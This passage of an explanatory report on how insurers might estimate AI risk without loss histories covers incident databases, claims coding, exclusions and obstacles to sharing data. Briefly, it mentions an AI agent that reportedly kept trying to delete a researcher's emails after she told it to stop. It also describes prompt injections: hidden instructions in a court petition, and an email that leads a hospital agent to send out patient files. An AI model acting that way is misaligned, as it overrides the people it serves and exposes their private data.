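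Economists call this approach *partial identification*. The analyst reports every value that the data and some defensible assumptions allow, instead of assuming whatever is needed to get a single number. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying the economist Charles Manski's bounds to incident databases, because they were designed for data that are missing for unknown reasons.

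Suppose an insurer asks 250 hospitals whether their triage tool contributed to an incident last year. Two hundred answer, and three of them say yes. Any number of the other 50 might have had an incident, so the true share is between 3/250 and 53/250, or 1.2% and 21.2%. The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of hospitals that did not answer. The range would be just as wide if the insurer asked 2,500 hospitals and a fifth again did not answer.

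Ordinary statistical error shrinks as data accumulate. A count of 30 has a 95% Poisson interval of about 20 to 43, so the upper limit is roughly twice the lower. The capture rate, by contrast, is uncertain by a factor of 20, and collecting more press reports does not narrow that range. The Poisson interval alone therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

Exposure is usually a third unknown. If the 30 reports came from between 10,000 and 20,000 system-years of use, the frequency lies between 7.5 and 300 incidents per 1,000 system-years, which is too wide a range for an insurer to set a premium.

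Measuring the capture rate would narrow the range. The insurer could examine the full files of a few hospitals, count the incidents in them and check how many had become public. If two of 20 incidents were public, its best estimate of the rate would be 10%, but with so few cases the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The implied total would still range from about 95 to 2,400. With 20 public incidents out of 200, it would range from about 200 to 480. The insurer would need access to private files, but far fewer than for a full claims history.

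Comparing two public databases may be a cheaper way to estimate the total number of incidents, but it would miss most of those that no newspaper covered, which are the ones the insurer is trying to count. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But AIID and AIM both depend on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap heavily.

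### How low the capture rate can be

Deepfake investment scams give some idea of how much public databases miss. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 such incidents in AIID for 2025. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud that year. About 4,400 of them mentioned AI, and these reported losses of $632 million. Many victims would not know that a face or voice was fake, so the number of complaints in which AI played a part is probably between 4,400 and 73,000.

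Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud report it to a government body or a consumer organisation. If that rate held here, there would be roughly 90,000 to 1.5 million victims. The surveys behind the 4.8% figure date from 2005 to 2017, so these totals are very rough.

An AIID incident may be a whole advertising campaign rather than one victim, so dividing 21 by 90,000 does not give a meaningful capture rate. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the total number of victims in the 21 incidents, and the estimate ranged from 23 to 970,166. An analyst needs to define what counts as one incident before calculating a capture rate.

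Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate a quantity if its plausible values span more than a factor of 100. The range of 150 to 3,000 would pass this test, but the range for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition was too wide. Campaigners had documented two cases a year in the United States, while federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over roughly five years. Nobody had counted the searches by state and local police, who run most of them.

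Even the lower end of a range can be too high. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database that counts some incidents twice is still likely to give a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. This is probably right for AI as a whole, but less reliable for a narrow question with few matches. If five of the insurer's 30 reports are duplicates and another five are allegations that turn out to be false, it has evidence of only 20 incidents. Many AIID titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly", and Hinton notes RAND's caution that not all incidents have been confirmed.

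### Why a count rises

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × frequency × capture rate

A database's incident count can double because twice as many people use the product, because the product has become twice as dangerous, or because journalists report twice as large a share of incidents. The insurer's total claims would rise in either of the first two cases, but the risk per user would rise only in the second.

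Self-harm cases involving chatbots are a good test because all three have probably changed. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in the United States where a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two in AIID for 2024 and 17 for 2025. In AIM, they found eight for 2024 and 55 for 2025. They estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots for emotional support rose from 64 million to 88 million over the same period.

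Growth in use therefore explains an increase of about 40%. Relative to use, AIM's count still rose fivefold and AIID's sixfold. Mengesha and colleagues classify the risk as escalating, with low to medium confidence in the harm trend. But lawsuits over chatbots and suicide became major news in 2025. If reporters and families became five times as likely to connect a death with a chatbot, AIM would show the same increase with no change in the danger. The method works with a low capture rate only if that rate stays roughly constant, which is hard to believe for this topic in these two years.

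They also cite OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They use this as a proxy for harm, but it seems closer to a measure of exposure because it counts people who were at risk when they talked to the chatbot, not those who received a harmful answer. This figure from the developer is better exposure data than anything in the public databases.

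The databases' methods also change. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate procedure for entries before November 2024, so a jump around that date may come from the new software. AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with the 108 that Atherton's February 2026 roundup records for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that after seeing reports of AI-made videos around the country's election, he searched the local press for earlier ones. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

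His research also found incidents that an ordinary search had missed. One person reading the local news of one small country added a tenth of the entries for one quarter, so incidents in many other countries are presumably just as underreported.

Late entries distort the most recent years most. One of the 148 is an allegation that an AI-enabled surgical navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke in May 2023. A hospital's insurer would want to know about such an event, but it was added three years later. The AI Incident Database (2026) likewise added a 2023 deepfake of the footballer Luka Modrić only this year. A chart of incidents by date will therefore tend to show too few for the last year or two, even if it shows a rise.

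One way to allow for press attention is to compare incident coverage with all news about AI. The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news depends on product launches and share prices as well as on how much AI is used. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the same data more modestly, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage, which AIM can measure.

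### Attack data for connected devices

The best-known public data on connected devices come from security research. They describe attacks and flaws in great detail but were never meant to record losses.

BoT-IoT is a widely used example. Researchers at UNSW Canberra in Australia built a laboratory network with simulated devices, including a smart fridge, a thermostat and a garage door, then attacked it and recorded the traffic so that others could train software to recognise attacks. Of about 73 million records, fewer than 10,000 are normal traffic. The researchers needed plenty of attacks to study, so this proportion does not show how often such devices are attacked in ordinary use. CICIoT2023, a later dataset from the University of New Brunswick in Canada, uses 105 devices and 33 kinds of attack. Its traffic is more realistic, but the researchers still decided when each attack would happen.

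*Honeypots* are decoy devices that record attacks by real criminals. A honeypot imitates a poorly protected camera or router, and its owner logs every attempt to break in. Because the owner knows how many decoys ran and for how long, the log can be used to calculate the frequency of attempts per decoy per day. But that frequency applies to devices deliberately left open to the internet. The hospital's pumps are on an internal network, where they should face far fewer attackers. Honeypots also aren't used to treat patients, so a successful break-in causes no patient harm or resulting financial loss to record.

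Vulnerability lists count flaws. The main one, CVE, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, and a companion scoring system rates its technical severity from 0 to 10. A flaw gets one identifier whether it affects ten devices or ten million. A manufacturer that searches its own products and publishes what it finds may have more entries than a careless competitor. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is closer to a record of incidents, but it doesn't record how many victims there were.

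A formula from Srivastava and Sah helps to show what is missing. They wrote it for automated AI systems, but it fits a pump equally well:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that the failure leads to harm given how automated the system is, and E[S | H] is the mean severity of that harm. Attack data can help estimate P(F). P(H | F, A) depends on factors such as whether a nurse notices a wrong dose, and E[S | H] depends on medicine and law.

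Suppose honeypots suggest 1,000 break-in attempts per device a year, and that the hospital's 1,000 pumps face the same rate. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and one break-in in 100 injures somebody, the pumps will produce one injury every ten years. If both rates are ten times higher, the pumps will produce ten injuries a year, but the honeypot log will be the same.

### What the public records are good for

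One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen, even if the database missed many similar cases. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) recommends public incident reports for this reason, as a guide to the kinds of things that can go wrong. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the reports help identify scenarios but don't provide their probabilities.

Atherton's latest batch contains several scenarios that an underwriter might not have thought of. Someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. An AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails even though she told it to stop. Robotaxis drove into a flooded road and into closed construction zones. Any hospital whose software reads letters from outside could also receive hidden instructions, as in the court case, and it can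 test for this before it knows how common the trick is.

The records also help to classify causes. RAND drew six categories from the incidents and lawsuits together: model error, security weaknesses, breaches of information rights and copyright, breaches of civil and personal rights, fraud, and bad governance by management. An insurer can use such a list to check its policy wording and decide what to ask a customer. Security staff can use the recordings of device attacks to test detection software, and CISA's list to decide which flaws to fix first.

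The databases give the best early warning of harms that are new and conspicuous. AIID's July entries include a report of a ransomware operator that used a language model to run its attacks, and one credible case of that kind may justify a new question on an application form. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that a database of past incidents can only contain harms that have already happened, and the worst may not have happened yet. Less conspicuous failures may also happen many times before one reaches the news. So an insurer that finds two or three reports about the same triage tool shouldn't calculate a rate from them, but has good reason to ask the developer for its complaint files.

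## Who holds the loss records and why they stay private

A developer will probably refuse to give an insurer its complaint files, and the files alone wouldn't be enough to set a premium. For example, the developer of a triage tool may know how often it ranked patients too low, but the hospitals know which patients were harmed, and whoever paid the claims knows how much they cost.

### What each holder has

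| Holder | Incidents | Exposure | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, internal incident reports, customer complaints | Rankings made, by version | Its own legal costs and settlements |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Staff reports, overrides, patient records | Patients ranked at that hospital | Extra care, staff time, payments to patients |
| Insurer | Claims from its customers | Number of policies, customers' size | Payments and legal fees |
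| Device maker | Returned devices, fault logs, complaints | Devices sold, sometimes hours in use | Repairs, refunds and recalls |
| Security or law firm | Detailed investigations of single events | None | Its own fees, sometimes the client's losses |

A developer that runs the tool on its own servers can log every ranking and the version that made it, so it can measure exposure better than anyone else. But its log ends when the ranking appears on the hospital's screen, so it doesn't show whether the patient recovered. Some customers also require the developer to delete their data. If customers run a model on their own computers, its developer may have no logs.

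Contracts affect who holds the cost records. CSIS explains that the large model developers cap their liability but make an exception for copyright claims, which they promise to cover for business customers. The promise doesn't extend to injury, discrimination or defamation. Developers therefore probably hold the cost records for many copyright disputes, and their customers those for most injuries.

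Some of the largest losses may never reach an outside insurer. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. According to CSIS, Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. The records of what a captive pays stay inside the group unless it passes some of the risk to a reinsurer.

The hospital can see what happened to the patient, but it has too few cases to estimate how often incidents occur. At three incidents per 1,000 system-years, the rate in the earlier example, a hospital with one system would expect an incident about every 333 years.

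Insurers cover many customers, but they often don't hear about losses smaller than the policy's excess, the amount the customer has to bear. If the excess is $50,000, a hospital may settle a $20,000 complaint without telling its insurer. Insurers also measure exposure crudely. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, note that insurers often price cyber policies on little more than the customer's revenue and industry, plus expert judgement. Revenue indicates how large a hospital is, but not how many patients its triage tool ranked.

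A connected pump can send its maker *telemetry*, automatic reports of faults, alarms and hours of use. When a hospital returns a faulty pump, the maker's engineers can find out what broke. But the fault log doesn't show whether a patient got too much morphine, and a hospital that repairs its own pumps may send nothing back.

Security firms and law firms often have the best account of why an incident happened, because a client has paid them to find out. They can't estimate how often such incidents happen, since clients call them only when something has gone badly wrong. They also owe their clients confidentiality.

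To combine data on incidents, exposure and costs, an analyst would have to match the developer's log entry, the hospital's patient record and the insurer's payment for the same event. All three organisations would have to agree to this, and their records would need a common reference.

### Claims filed under other names

Insurers have cost records from many customers. But AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in commercial insurers' claims data, though it came second in Allianz's annual survey of business risks, according to a November 2026 press release from Allianz Commercial, an insurer of large companies (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026).

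Allianz says many AI losses end up under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability insurance, which covers executives against claims over how they ran a company (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). According to the company, most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in these claims, and insurers' customers may not know that AI was involved either, because employees use public AI tools without approval.

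*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* gives examples of how the filing works: an invented citation in a legal document looks like professional negligence, and a fake video of an executive looks like crime. If the triage tool contributed to a death, the hospital's insurer would probably file the claim under medical malpractice, as it would for any other late diagnosis.

A claims handler who wanted to record AI's role would first need to decide what counts. Allianz distinguishes four types of loss:

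- direct, where the AI causes the harm (a truck crash victim claimed that a driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in the blind spot)
- AI-related, where AI matters but the loss has a wider cause (investors sue executives for exaggerating what their AI can do, known as "AI washing")
- AI-accelerated, where criminals use AI (a deepfake video call cost the engineering firm Arup £20 million)
- AI-dependency, where something else fails and reliance on AI makes the loss worse

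In one case, an outage hit the platform that a large retailer used for AI forecasting and stock control. Warehouse staff switched to paper and picked the wrong products. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, says that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. Another insurer could reasonably count all, part or none of that claim as an AI loss. AI-washing claims don't help estimate how often AI systems fail, because the system may have worked well or never existed.

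Often nobody can establish whether AI was involved. Allianz's *AI Risk*, an article from July 2026, describes a "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. For example, the victim of a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Daum calls confirmed AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many losses are hidden, but the claims data can't show how many because nobody has identified them. The press release also cites an MIT project's count of AI incidents, which rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025, but it doesn't measure what insurers paid. Allianz sells insurance, so it has some interest in companies believing they are underinsured.

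Allianz is building a framework to record AI as a cause of loss across all its policy types. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance firm Armilla AI have also suggested treating AI as a separate risk class. For loss data, a cause code on every claim would probably work better than a separate class, because the same death can be both a malpractice claim and an AI incident. Neither change would identify old claims that involved AI. If a handler wrote "delayed diagnosis" in 2025, a search for "AI" won't find the file, and someone would have to ask the hospital what software it was using.

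### Policies that don't mention AI

Claims handlers also have little reason to ask about AI when the policy doesn't mention it. RAND's researchers read the policy documents that US insurers had filed with state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group does neither, according to Hinton's summary of the study. RAND inferred the size of this group by elimination rather than counting it. An insurer can belong to different groups for different products.

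Insurers call this kind of exposure "silent", a term from cyber insurance. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, they realised they might have to pay for cyberattacks under policies written without them in mind. Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to state whether they covered cyber losses.

A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated because several types of liability policy already cover it without naming it. They expect policies that expressly cover AI to grow as cyber insurance did. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, attributes more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents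 to conventional policies. AIUC sells dedicated AI cover, so it benefits if insurers see that exposure as a problem.

RAND is more cautious than Abraham and Sharkey, concluding that silence leaves cover possible but makes disputes more likely. This disagreement matters less for loss data, because even if every silent policy paid in full, insurers would still file the payments as malpractice or cyber losses.

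### The Berliner criteria

Some of insurers' doubts about AI concern whether they can insure it at all. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, scored generative AI on nine insurability criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. A red score means the risk doesn't meet a requirement of traditional insurance, yellow means it poses some challenges, and green means it poses few.

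| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance | Hard to judge where nobody has validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss (red) | One it can afford | One fault could disrupt many services or go on for a long time |
| Average loss (red) | A moderate one | Fines and reputational damage could be large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate it | Little data, and uses differ widely |
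| Information asymmetry (red) | Customers know little that it doesn't | It can't check how customers manage their AI |
| Premiums | High enough for the insurer, affordable for the customer | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | High enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that fits social values | Harmful or biased content |
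| Legality | Clear law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

CSIS counts three reds, five yellows and one green, but it lists loss frequency among the reds in its opening summary and replaces it with average loss in its detailed discussion. The detailed discussion is correct, because the Geneva Association's own summary singles out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry. For loss frequency, the association expects enough losses to work with in the medium term.

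The association describes its scoring as subjective and open to debate. The red for average loss seems especially uncertain because, according to the assessment, little historical data exists for calculating an average. The rating reflects potential losses from AI failures rather than recorded ones.

The hospital's triage tool would probably do better than the table suggests. The association considers traditional AI, which makes predictions within a narrow task, more predictable and easier to insure than generative AI. But the insurer would still know much less about the tool than the hospital. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed a section to the assessment, points out that insurers can often judge cyber risk from public data, whereas AI is mostly inside companies. An underwriter can scan the hospital's internet-facing computers but can't see from outside whether nurses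 check the tool's rankings.

This asymmetry also affects the data that insurers will collect. Eling, Jia and Wang warn in *Insights* that companies with riskier AI are more likely to seek cover. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, those that had suffered severe failures were more interested in insurance. If such firms are the first to buy AI policies, the first claims records will overstate how often incidents happen to businesses in general.

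### How exclusions spread in 2026

In 2026 more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI, according to CSIS. They include Chubb, Travelers and companies in the Berkshire Hathaway group. ISO, a firm that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions.

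ISO's exclusion applies to generative AI, so it shouldn't affect a triage tool that only ranks patients. W. R. Berkley's bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. With that wording in its policy, the hospital might lose its cover if a lawyer merely alleged that AI had contributed to a death.

The table CSIS uses to illustrate the retreat isn't good evidence of a change in 2026, because the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 document by the broker Aon. CSIS counts 90 of the table's 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type as excluded, but according to the original key, customised cover can restore the excluded items.

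AI exclusions are likely to make the data worse. An insurer that refuses a claim records no payment, so the loss doesn't appear in its cost data. A hospital that expects a refusal also has a reason not to look for or mention AI's role. An insurer that sells AI cover has to ask which systems a customer uses and what went wrong, but the shortage of data discourages insurers from selling this cover, which would produce more data.

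### Lawsuits and privileged investigations

Companies that hold good records have several reasons not to share them, and the risk of lawsuits may be the most important. In US litigation, each side has to hand over relevant documents in a process called *discovery*. Suppose the triage tool's developer has a list of forty wrong rankings, which its engineers could use to decide what to fix. A patient's lawyer could use the same list to show that the developer knew about the problem, and if the developer then did nothing, a jury might add punitive damages.

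But if a patient sues, the developer will probably have to hand over the list in discovery, whether or not it has shared the list with insurers. Sharing mainly raises the chance that someone learns there is a reason to sue. Leaving the hospital, the patient and the exact date out of the shared records reduces that risk. A developer that keeps no list also takes a legal risk, because a court could find it negligent for selling a medical tool without monitoring its errors.

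Companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation of a serious incident. *Privilege* protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protection is certain to apply. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The ruling gives lawyers a reason to ask investigators to write less down, which leaves less for others to learn from.

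Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The hospital could keep its lawyer's analysis secret and still tell a pool that version 4.2 ranked a patient too low, that the patient died and that the settlement cost $600,000. Giving an insurer the investigation report itself is riskier, because sharing a privileged document with outsiders can end the protection.

An insurer needs only the facts of an incident, so privilege is a weak reason to withhold loss data. Liability is a stronger reason, because the same facts might help another patient sue. Removing names gives less protection when there are few incidents, since a lawyer may be able to guess which hospital was involved.

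### Penalties and the White House's advice

Regulators can also use a report against the company that filed it. CSIS notes that fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A developer that reports an incident might prompt an investigation, while a competitor that stays silent about the same fault escapes attention.

Staying silent is also risky, because regulators can punish concealment. In 2021 the publisher Pearson settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over misleading statements about a data breach. But a company that thinks nobody will find out will see little risk.

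The US government has tried both threats and leniency to get AI developers to report security incidents. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force warned developers that they must report and resolve such incidents or face unspecified consequences. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that at a meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The officials argued that older standards for taking action after a cyber incident may discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland's source is an unnamed official, because the meeting was not public.

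One objection to leniency is that it could hurt victims and law enforcement. Penalties discourage carelessness, and a company that expects leniency may spend less on safety. Advice to federal agencies doesn't remove a victim's right to sue, but victims often rely on a regulator's investigation for evidence they couldn't afford to gather themselves. An agency that has promised leniency may investigate less.

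An agency can't punish an incident it never hears about, though, so the policy gives up enforcement only for incidents the agency would have discovered anyway. A narrower promise would give up less. It could cover honest mistakes that a company reports promptly and exclude recklessness and concealment. Aviation's confidential reporting system has similar limits.

The advice may not persuade many developers, because a lawsuit can last much longer than 12 months and federal agencies can't prevent private claims or state prosecutions. The advice would also do little for the hospital's insurer, because it concerns critical cyber incidents, and a wrong triage ranking usually isn't critical to national security or caused by a cyberattack.

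### Reputation

Guo and colleagues cite reputation as a main reason public data on cyber incidents is scarce. Companies expect customers and investors to see a report as a bad sign. The first company to report has the most to lose, because the public will compare it with competitors that have reported nothing. For example, a hospital that published its triage errors could look more dangerous than one that never checked for them.

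This concern is much weaker when everyone reports. Guo and colleagues cite research that found recorded US data breaches rose substantially after states began to require notification. The rise suggests that companies had been keeping many breaches quiet, though breaches may also have become more common.

Reporting laws can't make companies disclose incidents they haven't noticed. Guo and colleagues also cite an IBM survey in which companies took more than 200 days on average to detect a data breach. An error in ranking patients might take longer to detect, because no stolen files turn up for sale to reveal it.

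A confidential pool would protect contributors' reputations even if the public became no more forgiving of errors. If 50 hospitals contribute records and receive only combined figures, patients can't use those figures to compare them. Hospitals are more willing to share on those terms, but patients lose useful information, since they might reasonably want to know which hospital has the most errors.

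### Trade secrets and personal data

A useful incident record can give the version, the type of error, the harm and the cost without explaining how the model works or revealing any code or training data. Developers may care more about keeping exposure figures private, because those would show competitors how many customers a developer has and which of its products are growing.

They could share a range instead. If a developer says that its tool ranked one million to two million patients, the calculated frequency is uncertain by a factor of two, much less than the factor of 20 from an unknown capture rate. Confidentiality agreements also help, since a company can normally share a trade secret under one without losing legal protection.

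Some holders withhold data because they sell it. According to Guo and colleagues, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database of US breaches is free for 2005 to 2019, but later records cost money. Commercial firms compile other databases. Researchers who pay can use the records but may not be able to publish them for others to check.

Patients' privacy is a more serious obstacle. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a hospital to share records after removing 18 types of identifier, if it knows of no way to identify patients from what is left. One of the 18 is any date more exact than the year, but the insurer might need the exact date to work out which version of the tool was running. The hospital can record the version number at the time and share that instead.

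Removing identifiers works less well for rare events. If only one patient died after a triage error in a certain state and year, and a local newspaper covered it, many people could identify the patient. The largest losses are the easiest to recognise, and they are also the ones insurers most need to estimate severity. A pool could group these losses into broad categories before releasing them, as statistical offices do with unusual cases, but insurers would then learn less about the extreme losses.

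### Competition law

Competitors can break competition law by sharing information that helps them coordinate prices. Insurers that discussed next year's premium for triage tools would take a serious legal risk. Sharing data on past losses is usually safer, particularly if an independent body combines the figures. US insurers also have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, which has helped them pool claims data for decades. The exemption is for the business of insurance, so it would not protect AI developers that exchanged incident records.

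An old US rule shows what a safer arrangement might require. Until 2023, the competition agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey of health care providers' prices or costs if a third party managed it and the data were more than three months old. At least five providers also had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than 25% of it.

A pool of several hundred hospitals could easily meet conditions like these, but a pool of model developers probably couldn't. Three companies account for more than 80% of deployments, so at least one of them must have more than a quarter of the market, and competitors could recognise its data in any combined figure. The agencies have since withdrawn the rule, which leaves companies to judge the legal risk for themselves, and a cautious company may not share its data even where sharing would be legal.

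### The free-rider problem

Even without legal risk, each firm would prefer to receive other firms' records without contributing its own. Suppose ten insurers could pool their AI claims. Preparing the records costs each insurer $30,000, and one insurer's records are worth $10,000 to each of the other nine. Each contribution therefore costs $30,000 and creates $90,000 of value, all of it for competitors.

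If the pool gives its results to all ten insurers, an insurer's net gain depends on what the others do:

| Other insurers that contribute | Gain if it contributes | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Four | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| None | −$30,000 | $0 |

The insurer is $30,000 better off in every row if it doesn't contribute. If all ten insurers reason this way, each gets nothing instead of the $60,000 it could have had.

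The usual solution is to give results only to contributors. Every figure in the last column then becomes zero, and an insurer profits from joining if at least four others join. With three others it breaks even, and with fewer it loses money. The pool can therefore last once it has enough members, but someone may need to pay the first few to join.

Large insurers are harder to persuade because they have less to gain. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of claims, so an insurer with 10 claims that gains access to 1,000 cuts its error by 90%. An insurer that already holds 900 of those 1,000 claims cuts its error by only 5%, while also helping its smaller competitors. The pool could charge members according to what they receive, or pay them according to what they contribute.

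*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would review each other's incidents. This might solve part of the free-rider problem, because a developer that helps pay for its competitors' failures has a strong reason to demand their records. It would still leave out hospitals, which hold most of the information about harm to patients.

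### What attackers could learn

Security is another reason to keep incident records private. Some AI incident reports, like reports of software flaws, give attackers information they can use, but others do not.

Suppose an AI tool that turns doctors' notes into billing codes enters the code for a fracture when the patient had a sprain. A report of the error and its cost wouldn't help anyone break into the hospital's computers, but a dishonest clinic could benefit if the report included the exact phrases that produce the more expensive code. If the report leaves those phrases out, the hospital has little security reason to keep it secret.

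An attacker might hijack a hospital's AI agent by hiding instructions in an email that tell the agent to send patient files to a stranger. If the incident report quotes those instructions, other attackers can copy them and may be able to use them on agents from other developers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites EchoLeak, a reported weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click from the victim. It has a CVE identifier, so an AI incident can also be a software flaw.

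Developers may also be unable to fix the underlying weakness quickly. The paper cites the programmer Simon Willison, who says agents are vulnerable when they have access to private data, read content from strangers and can send messages out. Many useful agents need all three, so waiting for a complete fix before sharing anything could mean waiting indefinitely.

An unpatched infusion pump is closer to the traditional software case. Attackers can learn what to look for from a report that names the model, firmware version and flaw. Hospitals may need months to install an update because they have to take pumps out of use to do it. Even a report without technical details confirms that someone has found a way in.

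The decision to share the report should depend mainly on whether someone could use it to repeat the incident on purpose. The hospital's insurer needs only the number of incidents, the hours of use and the costs. The pump maker could share these at once and withhold the hidden instructions and the details of the flaw until hospitals had installed the update.

The firmware version is harder to share safely because the insurer needs it to see whether an update changed the risk, but an attacker could use it to choose a target. A pool could keep the version numbers private and publish only combined results, but attackers would then have a reason to steal its database.

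## Estimating risk without a loss history

The hospital wants cover from next month, and its insurer still has no loss history for triage tools. The insurer can refuse, or it can estimate the risk from expert judgement, tests of the tool, claims on older products, logs of software activity, or scores for technical weaknesses. Each source provides some of the missing numbers, and the analyst usually has to assume the rest.

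### Splitting harm into steps

In a scenario model, the analyst lists the events that lead from a fault to a loss, gives each a probability, and combines the probabilities. This makes use of what people know about individual events. An emergency doctor might have a fair idea of how often staff overlook a triage tool's wrong ranking, even though few people could guess how often the tool will lead to a malpractice claim.

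Touzet and colleagues review the diagrams that engineers use to find these events. A *fault tree* starts from the harm, such as a patient who collapses in the waiting room, and works back to every combination of causes. An *event tree* starts from a fault, such as a wrong ranking, and branches at each safeguard, first on whether the nurse notices and then on whether the doctor does.

If harm requires every event in a chain, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. If either of two independent failures is enough, the probability of harm is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

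Multiplying the probabilities of successive events works only if each probability is conditional on the events before it. Suppose a fifth of seriously ill patients arrive when the department is crowded. At those times the tool ranks 4% of them too low, and staff miss 20% of its errors. At quiet times the figures are 1% and 5%. The averages across all seriously ill patients are 1.6% and 8%, which multiply to about 0.13%. But the true share of these patients with a missed error is 0.20%, because the tool and the staff both fail more often when the department is crowded.

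A *Bayesian network* handles this by treating crowding as a cause of both failures and giving each failure separate probabilities for crowded and quiet times. Touzet and colleagues point out that the choice of causes is a strong assumption and hard to check. If an analyst leaves crowding out, more accurate average failure rates won't reveal the omission.

### Asking experts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for advanced AI. The researchers choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick a test of what an AI system can do, ask experts how a given test result would change each part, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a probability distribution of yearly losses.

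*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. The model for each kind has four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, they approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what attackers could achieve with an AI system able to complete them. For each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, which lets experts learn from each other before they give a final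 answer.

The simulation took all its values from one expert at a time. Mixing values from different experts would often have combined an optimist's low estimate for one part with a pessimist's high estimate for another, and the final range would have been too narrow.

Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for this one risk model, so for the full set of nine the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as five different experts. They could compare its estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

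In two scenarios, the results even implied that current AI makes attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model treating AI tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers. But the model also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the average, so some of the apparent fall in risk came only from a change in how the estimator expressed uncertainty.

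### How well the experts know their own limits

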